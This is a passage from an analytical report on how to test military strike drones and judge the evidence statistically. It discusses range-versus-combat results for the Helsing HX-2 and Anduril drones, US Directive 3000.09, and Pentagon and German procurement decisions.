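A common correction estimates how many independent flights the data are worth. If the team flies n flights in total and m on each day, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two flights on the same day, then

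effective number of flights = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a team flies 20 times without a failure, five times on each of four days. If ρ is 0, the day makes no difference and the upper limit on the failure rate is 14 percent. If ρ is 0.5, the 20 flights count as about 6.7 independent ones and the limit rises to 36 percent. If ρ is 1, all flights on the same day have the same outcome, so the team has only four independent observations and the limit is 53 percent.

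With ρ at 0.5, flying twice a day for ten days would lower the limit from 36 percent to 20 percent. The team can't measure ρ from a trial with no failures, so it has to use an estimate from earlier trials or report the limit for several values of ρ.

If every flight faces the same jammer, the results apply only to that jammer, no matter how many days or flights the team adds.

### Failure rates under chosen stress

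Testers choose hard conditions on purpose, so the failure rate in a stress test depends partly on their choices. If a drone fails on 8 of 20 flights with jamming and 1 of 20 without, its overall failure rate is 22.5 percent, but only because the testers jammed half the flights.

In the field the rate would be

(share of flights jammed × 0.40) + (share not jammed × 0.05).

With the same drone that failed 22.5 percent of the time on the range, a unit that meets jamming on a tenth of its flights would lose 8.5 percent of all its flights, and one that meets it on nine tenths would lose 36.5 percent. A trial report should therefore give separate results for each condition, so that readers can weight them by how often they expect to meet that condition.

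The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. Eight failures in 20 flights are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 19 to 64 percent, and the unit may not know how often its opponents will jam it. Untested conditions are a bigger problem because they have no measured failure rate to put into the formula, and leaving them out amounts to assuming that they never occur.

### The best drone and the last day

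Part of any competition winner's score is luck. If each of ten drones has a 50 percent chance of hitting its target on each flight, and each flies ten times, there is an 85 percent chance that at least one drone scores seven or more hits and a 43 percent chance that at least one scores eight or more. An organiser who publishes only the best score could report an 80 percent hit rate for a drone whose true rate is 50 percent.

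Luck of this kind can't explain a result like 17 hits in 17 launches, because a drone that hits half its targets would achieve that only about once in 131,000 tries. But a drone that hits 90 percent would achieve it one time in six, so the best of several good drones can easily look perfect. Testers can correct for this by flying the winner again and counting only the new flights.

Reporting only the last day has a similar effect if the team decides when to stop based on the results. There is a good reason to report that day, since only the last flights used the final version of the software. But a drone that fails on three flights in ten has a 73 percent chance of producing five successes in a row at some point in 20 flights. If the team stops testing as soon as that happens, the last day will show no failures.

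Stopping after bad results distorts the count in the other direction. Insiders told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that Stark left the range in Kenya early because its tests were going badly, The Jerusalem Post reported. If so, Virtus's two misses there may make it look somewhat worse than a full set of attempts would have.

Chen and Weng (2026) explain in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a number of flights fixed in advance. The simplest solution is to freeze the software and announce how many more flights will count. Chen and Weng instead use a method that lets testers stop whenever they like. They imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a claim about the drone, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching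 20 dollars. So if the gambler reaches 20 dollars, testers can reject the claim, no matter when they stop.

Suppose the claim is that a drone succeeds on exactly half its flights. The gambler stakes half the money on success each time, so a success multiplies it by 1.5 and a failure by 0.5. After eight successes in a row, the dollar has become 25.63, and testers can reject the claim. If they had fixed the number of flights in advance, five successes in five flights would have been enough, but they need three more because they are free to stop at any time.

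### Adding simulation and earlier versions

A team that can afford only 20 live flights usually has other evidence, such as thousands of simulated flights and results from the previous version. Bayesian methods can combine this evidence with the live results. They describe the uncertain success rate with a probability distribution and update it as results come in.

For pass/fail results, the team starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which treats all success rates as equally likely, and adds the real results. Twenty flights without a failure give 21 successes and 1 failure. khuston (2021), a blog post on pass/fail data, gives a spreadsheet formula for calculating a lower bound on the success rate from these counts. BETA.INV(0.05, 21, 1) returns 0.867, so there is a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below about 13 percent. This is close to the 14 percent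 from the earlier method.

The team can then add the other evidence at a discount, because a simulated flight tells it less than a real one.

| Evidence | Successes and failures | Weight | Counted as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting assumption | 1 and 1 | 100% | 1 and 1 |
| Simulated flights | 980 and 20 | 5% | 49 and 1 |
| Earlier version, live | 16 and 4 | 25% | 4 and 1 |
| Current version, live | 20 and 0 | 100% | 20 and 0 |
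| Total | | | 74 and 3 |

Using 74 and 3 in the formula lowers the limit on the failure rate from 13 to 8 percent. With live flights alone, the team would have needed about 35 clean results to reach 8 percent, so the extra evidence saved them roughly 15 flights.

The pooled estimate depends on the weights, which somebody has to choose. At a weight of 5 percent, the simulation counts as 50 flights and outweighs the 20 real ones. If the current version had succeeded on only 16 of its 20 live flights, the live results alone would put the failure rate at about 23 percent, but the pooled estimate would be 9 percent, hiding a serious problem. Old flights can also mislead, since the engineers may have repaired the faults that caused their four failures, and the new software may have lost abilities the old version had. Teams should set the weights before the live flights and publish the live result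 next to the pooled one.

Measuring the simulator's error is better than guessing a weight. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) pair each real trial with a simulation of the same situation, average the difference between the two, and use that average to correct the results of a much larger set of simulations. In the example, if the simulator had predicted success on all 20 live flights and the drone had succeeded on 16, the simulator would be too optimistic by 20 percentage points. Subtracting this from its 98 percent gives 78 percent, close to the 80 percent success rate in the live flights.

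Badithela and colleagues tested the method on robots that handle objects, and it reduced the number of real trials needed by a useful but modest 20 to 25 percent. The method needs trials chosen at random from the situations of interest, and it stops helping when the simulator's errors vary too much between situations. For a drone, a matching simulation would have to reproduce the wind and interference of each flight, which is possible only if the team measured both on the aircraft.

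Chen and Weng's method doesn't need pairs. It uses simulators only to decide how the gambler should bet, and only real results determine the winnings. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but it can't make the interval wrong. With 30 or fewer real trials, their intervals were about a third narrower than those of the methods they compared. The guarantee assumes that the real flights are independent and come from the conditions the drone will meet, so it wouldn't hold for 20 flights on one afternoon against one jammer.

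## Do results on the range hold in combat?

Helsing's HX-2 hit in all 17 launches on a German range but in only 5 of 14 in Ukraine. That difference is too large to be luck, so the drones, the crews or the conditions must have differed.

### The HX-2 in Ukraine

The HX-2 is a 12-kilogram strike drone launched from a catapult. Helsing says its range is up to 100 kilometres. Odessa Journal reports that once the operator has confirmed a target, the software can guide the drone to it even if jamming cuts the command link.

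Only 25 percent of Helsing's HX-2 drones were able to launch in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, according to Kyiv Post's account of an internal German presentation. People familiar with the tests blamed the catapult. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, by Kutielieva and Balachuk, reports that a unit under General Gunter Schneider, a department head at Germany's defence ministry, compiled the presentation in November 2025. Bloomberg described it in January 2026.

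Kyiv Post wrote that the drones also lacked all the AI components for finding targets by camera and for guidance in mid-flight and on the final approach. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports only that some functions were missing. Bloomberg's sources said that jamming near the front cut the drones' links with their operators. The two faults make each other worse, because guidance on the final approach should take over when the link fails.

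The launch figure is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. One launch in four attempts is compatible with a true launch rate of 1 to 81 percent, while 25 launches in 100 attempts are compatible with a rate of 17 to 35 percent. Even with 100 attempts, the result could be mostly due to one faulty catapult.

Helsing said it was unaware of the presentation and rejected many of the findings, including the high rate of failed launches. It told The Defense Post that Bloomberg's main source was "unapproved and unverified". A spokeswoman for the German defence ministry confirmed that the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the document. This is a reason to treat its figures with caution, though they could still be right.

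Helsing said that Ukraine had successfully tested the HX-2 at the front and approved it for use there, that more than six units had asked to order it, and that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. It called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" but gave no figure, and said it was too early to draw conclusions about performance at the front. The requests suggest that soldiers found the drone useful, but because Germany pays for these drones, a unit might want 1,000 of them even if most missed.

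The company also cited hit rates at or near 100 percent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. It was confident that such results would carry over to the battlefield, including under jamming.

The count of 5 hits in 14 comes from the German newspaper Die Welt, which cited a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry. According to Militarnyi's summary, the newspaper blamed unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets, and rigid touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres; Russian air defences had little to do with most of the misses. Five in 14 is 36 percent, but only 25 percent of the drones in Bloomberg's report took off, so the two figures can't describe the same set of attempts. If the 14 included only drones that took off, and only a quarter of launches worked, about 9 percent of attempts would have ended in a hit.

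### A day near Pokrovsk

A reporter from the German broadcaster DW watched one crew use the HX-2 in March 2026 (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The soldiers had picked a day with a good forecast for wind, rain and cloud. They assembled the drone in a strip of forest while watching a detector for Russian drones, then waited a few hours for the order to launch. The motor failed to start, and the crew then had trouble connecting with the ground station. The drone took off on the second attempt, but by then the sky had clouded over. The pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew gave up. On their next deployment, without the reporter, they hit a truck, and they credited the better weather.

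The crew made at least three attempts to launch, flew twice and attacked once, hitting the target. Their hit rate depends on whether one counts attempts, flights or attacks, and a company, a soldier and a critic could each correctly report a different figure.

Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had flown too rarely at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was adapting the drone to Russia's constantly changing electronic warfare. The company did not answer DW's question about the current hit rate.

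The HF-1, an earlier and simpler drone that Helsing developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer, also did poorly at first. The unit's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, saw it improve after Helsing responded to feedback, and said it had since hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk. This is encouraging for the HX-2, though it is one man's figure without a count. According to the German presentation, 40 percent of the delivered HF-1s were still in Ukraine's stores. If units that disliked the drone stopped flying it, the remaining users would be the ones it suited best.

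### Newer results

By June 2026 the HX-2's reputation had recovered considerably. InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026) relays another Die Welt report, about a US Army exercise in Lithuania with jamming similar to Russia's. An American reconnaissance drone couldn't work effectively there, so soldiers used the HX-2 to search for targets as well as strike them. Helsing said it had substantially modernised the drone after its use in combat.

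The newest information about combat comes from an industry source cited by the defence publication Janes. The source said that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025, and that some users praised the drone for reaching targets near Donetsk where Russia jams Starlink, the satellite internet service that many other drones depend on (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*). Analysts at Defense Express, a Ukrainian outlet, cautioned that these claims are hard to check independently (24 Канал, *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход*).

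Helsing told DW that there had been too few flights to judge. That statement and the figure of thousands of missions could both be true, despite the apparent conflict, if most of the flying came later. In January the company said it was delivering several hundred drones a month. At 300 a month, Ukraine would have received 2,700 by October.

Good records of two thousand missions would be enough to estimate a hit rate to within about two percentage points. Such records could settle the argument and may already exist, but neither Ukraine nor Helsing has published a combat hit rate to replace the 5 in 14.

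Range results keep arriving much faster than combat results. Helsing told Janes that the HX-2 had a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of trials in Portugal. The trials, which ended in October, included moving targets and complete jamming of satellite navigation. In November the HX-2 and Stark's Virtus both passed live-fire trials in Germany, but the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates, according to Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*. The German army chief watched Helsing's drones hit tanks at the Rūdninkai range in Lithuania, according to Mukhina (2026), in *German army chief watches drones from Helsing company that supplies weapons*.

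The German live-fire trials covered the approach to the target and the effect of the warhead, but most of the problems in Ukraine came earlier in the mission.

| Stage | Trouble in Ukraine | What a range trial needs in order to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | Faulty catapults; a motor that did not start | Soldiers with their own launchers, and a count that includes failed launches |
| Connection | Occasional failure to link with the ground station | Crews who unpack and set up the drone in the field |
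| Flight to the target | Cloud hampered navigation; jamming cut the link | Low cloud, and jamming of the command link as well as satellite navigation |
| Attack | Unstable video, limited target acquisition, rigid touch controls | Soldiers who have to find the target themselves |

A drone could therefore pass every live-fire test and still fail at the front for the same reasons as in 2025. Germany hasn't finished qualifying either drone, so later tests may cover the other stages.

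### Anduril's Ghost and Altius

Anduril's Ghost, a reconnaissance drone, had a similar start. The company sent about 40 of them to Ukraine early in the war, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Four people told Reuters that the drone struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One with direct knowledge said Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt a flight plan. Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior said that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time. She said that an updated model, the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 and proved that the company had learned from the earlier problems.

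Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises a blog post in which Anduril acknowledged that the Ghost and the Altius, its winged drone for reconnaissance and strikes, had struggled early in the war. Anduril wrote that electronic warfare left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. The company reconsidered what its drones should do and how to build them, and it kept engineers beside Ukrainian units almost continuously, at its own expense, to collect data and update software. The Ghost X later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government tests of electronic warfare.

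This account is plausible, and franker about failure than most companies are. But the 10 to 15 percent figure is for drones in general, not the Altius specifically, and the post gives no results for the Ghost X against those standards. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss the equipment with Reuters, citing secrecy laws. Britain's defence ministry said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with its Altius drones.

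Drones that had served at the front still failed elsewhere. In January 2025, more than a year after the Ghost X reached Ukraine, a Ghost spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at an exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the fault. A spokesman for the US Army's 10th Mountain Division praised the Ghost X's performance in cold, hot and high places but wanted better power management in extreme cold. In November 2025 two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in Florida, one of them falling 8,000 feet (about 2.4 kilometres) after a plane released it. Anduril called these isolated examples among hundreds of tests. It said the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours but did not report the results of those flights.

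Performance on the range and performance in combat can each fail to predict the other. A redesign that helps a drone withstand Russian jamming, for example, may do nothing for its rotor, its battery at −30 °C or its launch from an aircraft.

Anduril's best figure comes from an exercise in which, the company says, an American brigade with the Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without it. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of effectiveness, and a comparison with units that lacked the Ghost X doesn't show how well the drone would survive Russian jamming.

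### Separating the causes

The simplest reason for results on the range and in combat to differ is that the drones themselves differ. If the HX-2s in Ukraine really lacked guidance for the final approach, soldiers can learn very little from the hit rate of a version that had it. Old combat results call for the same caution. Helsing says it has changed the HX-2 a lot, so the 5 hits in 14 may come from a version it no longer makes.

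Crews, launch conditions and targets also differ between the range and combat. On a range, the crew can usually fly when everything is ready, but near Pokrovsk the crew had to wait for an order and probably missed the clear sky as a result. The crew's commander told DW that the HX-2 can't distinguish destroyed vehicles from intact ones, which hardly matters on a range with one intact tank but does on a road lined with wrecks.

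The jamming may also have differed from that in combat. The Portuguese trials blocked satellite navigation completely, but Helsing's description of them doesn't mention the command link, which reportedly failed in Ukraine. The American exercise in Lithuania is better evidence about jamming because its organisers tried to imitate Russian methods.

Testers could find out how much each combat condition affects performance by adding them to range tests one at a time. Suppose they got these results.

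| Drone | Crew | Conditions | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test version | Company pilots | Range, old jammers | 90% |
| Front-line version | Company pilots | Range, old jammers | 75% |
| Front-line version | Soldiers | Range, old jammers | 65% |
| Front-line version | Soldiers | Range, current jammers | 45% |
| Front-line version | Soldiers | Combat | 36% |

The missing functions would then account for 15 percentage points, the crews for 10 and the newer jamming for 20. The last 9 points would come from everything the range hadn't reproduced. These shares can change with the order of the steps. Missing guidance might account for only a few points while the link works but 30 when it doesn't, so it would look more important if the testers introduced the current jammers first. Confirming a difference of 10 points takes hundreds of flights, so a trial of realistic size would reveal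 only the largest causes. A company could still use those results to decide whether to work on its catapult or its radio.

### An opponent who adapts

Better ranges can shrink all of these differences. They can't do the same for an opponent who changes tactics in response to the drone.

Suppose a drone hits 95 percent of its targets against one kind of jammer and 30 percent against another, and the range has only the first kind. After 95 hits in 100 flights, the compatible hit rates run from 89 to 98 percent. After 950 in 1,000, they run from 93 to 96. The testers are now very sure of their answer. The opponent then notices which jammer works and installs it at eight out of ten positions, so that the hit rate in combat becomes

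0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 30% = 43%.

Another 10,000 flights against the old jammer would only make the 95 percent estimate more precise, because the new jammer caused the drop to 43 percent.

Testers should buy the second jammer for the range because it would help. But engineers would then repair the weakness it exposed, and the opponent would look for another. When a drone does well against jamming, the enemy has a reason to change the jamming, and the most successful drones give it the strongest reason. Cold-weather results stay useful for years, because winters don't get colder in response to a drone that can operate at −20 °C.

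Early in the war, Ukraine used cheap civilian drones bought online, and Russian jamming often made them useless (Michigan Public, 2024). Adaptation has since helped both sides. Russia has fitted its long-range Shahed drones with larger antennas that resist jamming, and Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone (Livingstone, 2026, *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*). Russia's newer jet-powered Geran-4 uses speed and altitude to escape Ukraine's low-cost interceptors (Altman, 2026, *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*).

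Russia's Lancet and Molniya strike drones were long among its most effective weapons against Ukrainian positions and equipment near the front. But in the week to November 4, 2026, Ukraine's general staff counted 7,947 of them and reported stopping 7,225, or 91 percent, according to hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). These are the defender's own figures and may overstate its success. If a drone hit 90 percent of undefended targets on a range and the enemy stopped 91 percent of drones on the way, only about 8 in 100 would hit in combat, so the range result would be accurate but nearly useless for planning.

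Testers can't measure future jamming, but they can measure how quickly a company recovers from a surprise. Suppose an opponent changes methods every six weeks, and the drone hits 40 percent of its targets until its makers respond and 90 percent afterwards. A company that needs two weeks averages

(2 × 40% + 4 × 90%) / 6 ≈ 73%,

and a company that needs five weeks averages 48 percent. Their drones could have identical scores on the range. To tell them apart, organisers could introduce an unannounced jammer on the second day and time how long each company takes to restore its drone's performance. This would be a realistic exam, though only as demanding as the organisers are inventive.

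### Is the front the best place to test?

Anduril calls Ukraine "the most contested, data rich, and technologically volatile battlespace in the world", and many drone makers agree. At the front, the jamming is current, soldiers fly the drones, and the opponent adapts on its own. C4ISRNET reported in 2025 that most commercial firms can't get such conditions at home. The front also offers far more flights. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet drones in the summer of 2026, according to 24 Канал, more than five times the number of sorties in Gauntlet II. The HF-1 and the Ghost X seem to have improved because their makers listened to soldiers at the front.

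Those soldiers bear most of the consequences of a failure. When a motor fails to start on a range, engineers lose half an hour, but near Pokrovsk the technician and the electrician had to try again in the open with Russian drones in the area. A failed strike also leaves the target in place and takes up time the crew could have spent flying a drone they already trusted.

Records of combat flights are often poor. A crew under threat has more urgent work than measuring the strength of the jamming, and it can't repeat the flight with the enemy's jammers switched off. When a drone disappears behind the front, its log is usually lost too. Outsiders learn even less, because Ukraine has good reasons not to let Russia know which drones are failing. The soldiers near Pokrovsk told DW that they had found several faults but wouldn't make them public.

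The results that become public are a biased selection. Companies announce hits. Units that depend on a manufacturer for support and more drones have a reason to praise it, and those competing for funding may have a reason to leak bad results about a rival's product. Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* summarises a film in which another Ukrainian unit praises the HX-2 and Helsing's round-the-clock support, and reports only occasional defects in propellers and launchers. Bloomberg's report describes the same drone very differently. The film and the leaked German document could both be accurate if they describe different months and different batches.

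Testing at the front also lets the opponent learn about a drone, because anyone who recovers a wreck can study its radios and antennas. DroneXL (2025) noted that photographs of a crashed Altius in Ukraine have circulated on Telegram.

Some lessons apply mainly to this war. Part of the HX-2's appeal is that it doesn't need Starlink, which is unavailable in Russia and which Russia jams around Donetsk. SpaceX has also limited moving Starlink terminals to about 160 kilometres per hour, 24 Канал reported, while the HX-2 can reach 220. An army that has a different satellite link, or that expects to fight over the sea or in the Arctic, might rank the same drones differently.

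The front is therefore a very good place to discover that a drone doesn't work, but a poor place to measure how well it works. Companies should fix the problems they can find at home before they take a drone to Ukraine. Launchers, ground stations and touch controls can fail without any enemy action, and a few days of testing with ordinary soldiers on a muddy range would probably have exposed most of the faults that troubled the HX-2.

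A useful record of drone flights in combat could be short. For every attempted launch, it would list the software version, the weather, whether the link held and how the flight ended. Ukraine could share it with the manufacturer and the government that pays for the drones without publishing it. The crew near Pokrovsk already had a support chat with Helsing and a reconnaissance drone filming the strike, so recording this would add only a few lines of writing per flight.

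## Who decides that the evidence is enough?

In the United States, who decides depends on what the drone does and how the Pentagon buys it. A weapon that selects its own targets needs approval from three senior officials. In the Drone Dominance Program, a competition ranking determines how many drones the Pentagon orders. Since July 2025, troops have had more authority to test and buy small drones themselves.

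### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including drones that guide themselves to a target the operator chose. It doesn't cover unarmed aircraft, such as Anduril's Ghost, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. An attack drone that a pilot steers over a fibre-optic cable all the way to the target is therefore probably exempt, unless software flies the final approach.

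Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take practical countermeasures. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator. A trial against one old jammer that never changes would hardly meet this standard.

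The directive does not specify how many flights are enough or what failure rate is acceptable. An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS pointed out in CNAS (2023) that the new version replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is softer but more realistic, because no number of flights can ensure that a drone will work. Officials can still disagree about what is sufficient, because twenty flights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 percent, which one official might accept and another might not.

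To exercise the human judgment that the directive requires, trained operators need controls they can readily understand and clear feedback on the system's status. The drone in the imagined trial would have failed this requirement because its map showed it on course while it was drifting off.

A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself needs senior approval before formal development and again before it is fielded, or made available for operational use. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether to field it. They must verify, among other things, that testing covered possible enemy actions and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

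Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive systems don't need this review. Most of the strike drones in the recent trials attack only targets that an operator has chosen, so they need realistic testing but not the three signatures. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing, which applies however the Pentagon buys the weapon.

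Outsiders can't easily check how strictly officials apply the rules. In October 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Which changes need a new test

After a weapon's initial operational test, the services must test whether further changes have weakened its critical safety features. The directive requires them to use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, which helps make frequent updates affordable. A new mode of operation needs its own additional tests. A change in how the weapon moves between modes may require a new operational test of the whole system.

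Suppose the drone can fly a route, circle, approach a target or return home. Under the old software, it returned home if the link failed while it was circling. An update lets it approach the chosen target instead. The engineers may have changed only a few lines of code, but the drone now behaves very differently when the operator can't control it.

A drone may also need retesting even if nobody has modified it. The services must watch for changes in the operational environment that require more tests, which could include a new enemy jammer. A modified version of an autonomous weapon that senior officials have already approved needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved.

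*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent test office, gives more detailed guidance. Evaluators must keep some test data that the developers never see, and it should include examples unlike those in the training data. For a drone that recognises trucks, these might be images of snow-covered trucks on a range the developers have never visited. Evaluators must also assess whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected.

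The manual requires test plans to state when and how often developers retrain their models, including during a test event. Each programme also needs criteria for when to retest a system already in service. These rules would prevent many of the ambiguities in public accounts of recent trials, such as which software flew on which day.

The manual doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, so its procedures don't apply to a drone that learned its manoeuvres by trial and error in a simulator, though the directive still does. Under the directive, the test office approves test plans only for major programmes and others designated for its oversight, which may exclude a cheap strike drone. In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) added a guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems.

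### New rules and a smaller test office

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3, 2026, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published its proposals for new definitions. Testers should check whether a revised version has replaced the 2023 text before relying on its wording.

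The memorandum calls for both rigorous testing and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The priority given to each will depend on which barriers officials consider unnecessary.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A unit in Alaska could then learn that a unit in Germany had already seen the same fault. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

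The Senate draft would make the independent test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against adaptive opponents. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 then proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The armed services can still run good tests on their own, but they also buy the drones, and a small office can check only a few of their programmes.

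### Faster ways to buy

Defense News reported that Hegseth's memo of July 10, 2025 gave troops more authority to test and buy small drones directly. This gives more say to the people who will depend on the drone, and they have a strong reason to reject a bad one. But a single unit can usually make only a few flights, and it may not have a suitable jammer.

Suppose ten units each fly the same drone five times without a failure. Each unit can rule out only failure rates above 45 percent. If they pool their 50 flights, they can rule out rates above about 6 percent. To do so, they have to use the same software version and record their flights in the same way, and units that had failures must report them too.

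Another route is through the Defense Innovation Unit, which gives a "success memo" to a company that meets the requirements of its prototype contract. The memo allows any interested Pentagon office to move quickly to a production contract without repeating the competition, but a buyer should find out what the requirements were. If the contract required only flight without satellite navigation in summer, the memo doesn't show that the drone can operate with a jammed command link in winter.

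The memo may not lead to any purchase of Project Artemis's drones, which flew in Alaska. Trent Emeneker, the official in charge, had no buyer by July 2025. He said the services were reluctant to spend money on a drone that wasn't tailored to their own requirements. Their caution slowed the project, but it also kept drones that had just performed poorly under jamming from going straight into production.

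The Drone Dominance Program uses its rankings to decide how many drones to order from each company. After Gauntlet II, the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, according to Terrill. Large orders give companies a strong incentive to build better drones and to listen to the soldiers who fly them. But a ranking only compares drones with each other, so the best of 11 could have a hit rate of 90 percent or 50 percent.

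Luck can also affect the size of an order. If two drones each fly 81 times with an 80 percent chance of hitting, their totals will differ by four hits or more about half the time. In a close contest, a few lucky hits could add thousands of drones to a company's order. The programme limits the damage by buying in phases, so a company whose drones disappoint soldiers can lose the next order. The third phase is expected to start in spring 2027.

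The Pentagon is also concentrating authority over drones. A Hegseth memo created a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would go further. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its organisers aim for initial operations by October 1, 2027, and were to talk to Congress by the end of 2026 about its powers to buy equipment. The organisers wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has.

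Owen West, formerly the Drone Dominance Program's senior adviser, leads the effort. A command that buys drones and prepares forces to use them could fix faults faster than the separate offices that now divide the work. However, its staff would be judging their own purchases, which makes an outside evaluator more important.

### Germany's orders from Stark and Helsing

In November 2025 Germany planned to spend about €300 million each on strike drones from Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall, the country's largest arms company. The plan needed approval from parliament's budget committee. Stark's Virtus had recently missed its target in all four attempts, and Rheinmetall reportedly hadn't taken part in the October trials, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results*. Stark defended its record by saying that it had crashed "hundreds of times" and that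 this was how it developed its drones.

Rheinmetall didn't get a contract. In early 2026 Helsing and Stark received initial orders of €269 million each, for a German brigade in Lithuania. The Jerusalem Post reports that options could raise the combined value to €4.3 billion. Stark's contract could grow to €2.86 billion, which would make it the larger of the two, although its drone had done much worse in October.

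The decision is easier to defend than it looks, because both drones reportedly did well in trials in December, before Germany ordered them. Buying in stages also reduces the risk, since the initial orders are only about an eighth of the possible total and Germany can stop buying if the drones perform poorly.

How well this protects the army depends on what the companies have to prove before Germany exercises the options. The Jerusalem Post lists no such conditions. Testing continued after the orders, with the live-fire trials of November 2026.

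A simple and useful contract condition would require soldiers to fly 60 drones, chosen at random from the production line, under jamming and score at least 48 hits. A drone model with a true hit rate of 90 percent would almost always pass, while one with a true rate of 70 percent would pass about 6 percent of the time. Setting the pass mark in the contract would also prevent a later argument about whether 44 hits is enough.

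### How long to wait

The best argument for buying early is that soldiers waiting for a new drone have to use an older weapon or expose themselves to reach the same target. Emeneker said the United States would not have what it needed if it had to go to war tomorrow. Regular use also reveals faults that a week on a range can miss.

Suppose an army can launch 1,000 drones a month, and each has a 40 percent chance of hitting its target. Repairs would raise that chance to 70 percent.

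| Choice | Hits in six months |
| --- | --- |
| Wait two months for repairs, then start | 2,800 |
| Start now, with repairs ready after three months | 3,300 |
| Start now, with repairs ready after five months | 2,700 |

Starting now is better if the army learns quickly from its failures, but worse if nobody records them properly and repairs take five months. The case for starting now therefore depends on units keeping good records in the field, which they often can't do under fire.

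The table also counts every failure as a wasted drone, but some failures are much worse, such as an attack on the army's own soldiers. In a letter about the planned update to the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire and warned that adversaries could trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. The amount of evidence should depend on what a failure would do. The directive likewise ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A drone that tends to miss an isolated truck may be worth using while engineers improve it, but one that sometimes switches targets near friendly troops isn't.

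Buyers and makers can also stop testing too soon because they want a success. The Defense Innovation Unit had hoped that good results in Alaska would help persuade a military service to buy the Artemis drones, so the organisation running the test was also promoting the product. Emeneker deserves credit for telling reporters that the results were not what he had hoped for. But an evaluation shouldn't depend on the organiser's candour, especially when soldiers bear most of the risk of a wrong decision.

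Some delays can be cut without collecting less evidence. CNAS (2025) argues that test safety rules should account for the different risk to human lives when a system has no crew. If simpler safety approvals let a team fly 60 times in a week instead of 20, the decision can be faster and better informed.

### What a decision-maker should receive

A decision-maker doesn't need a long report. For the imagined drone that has to find a truck, one page could be enough.

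| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
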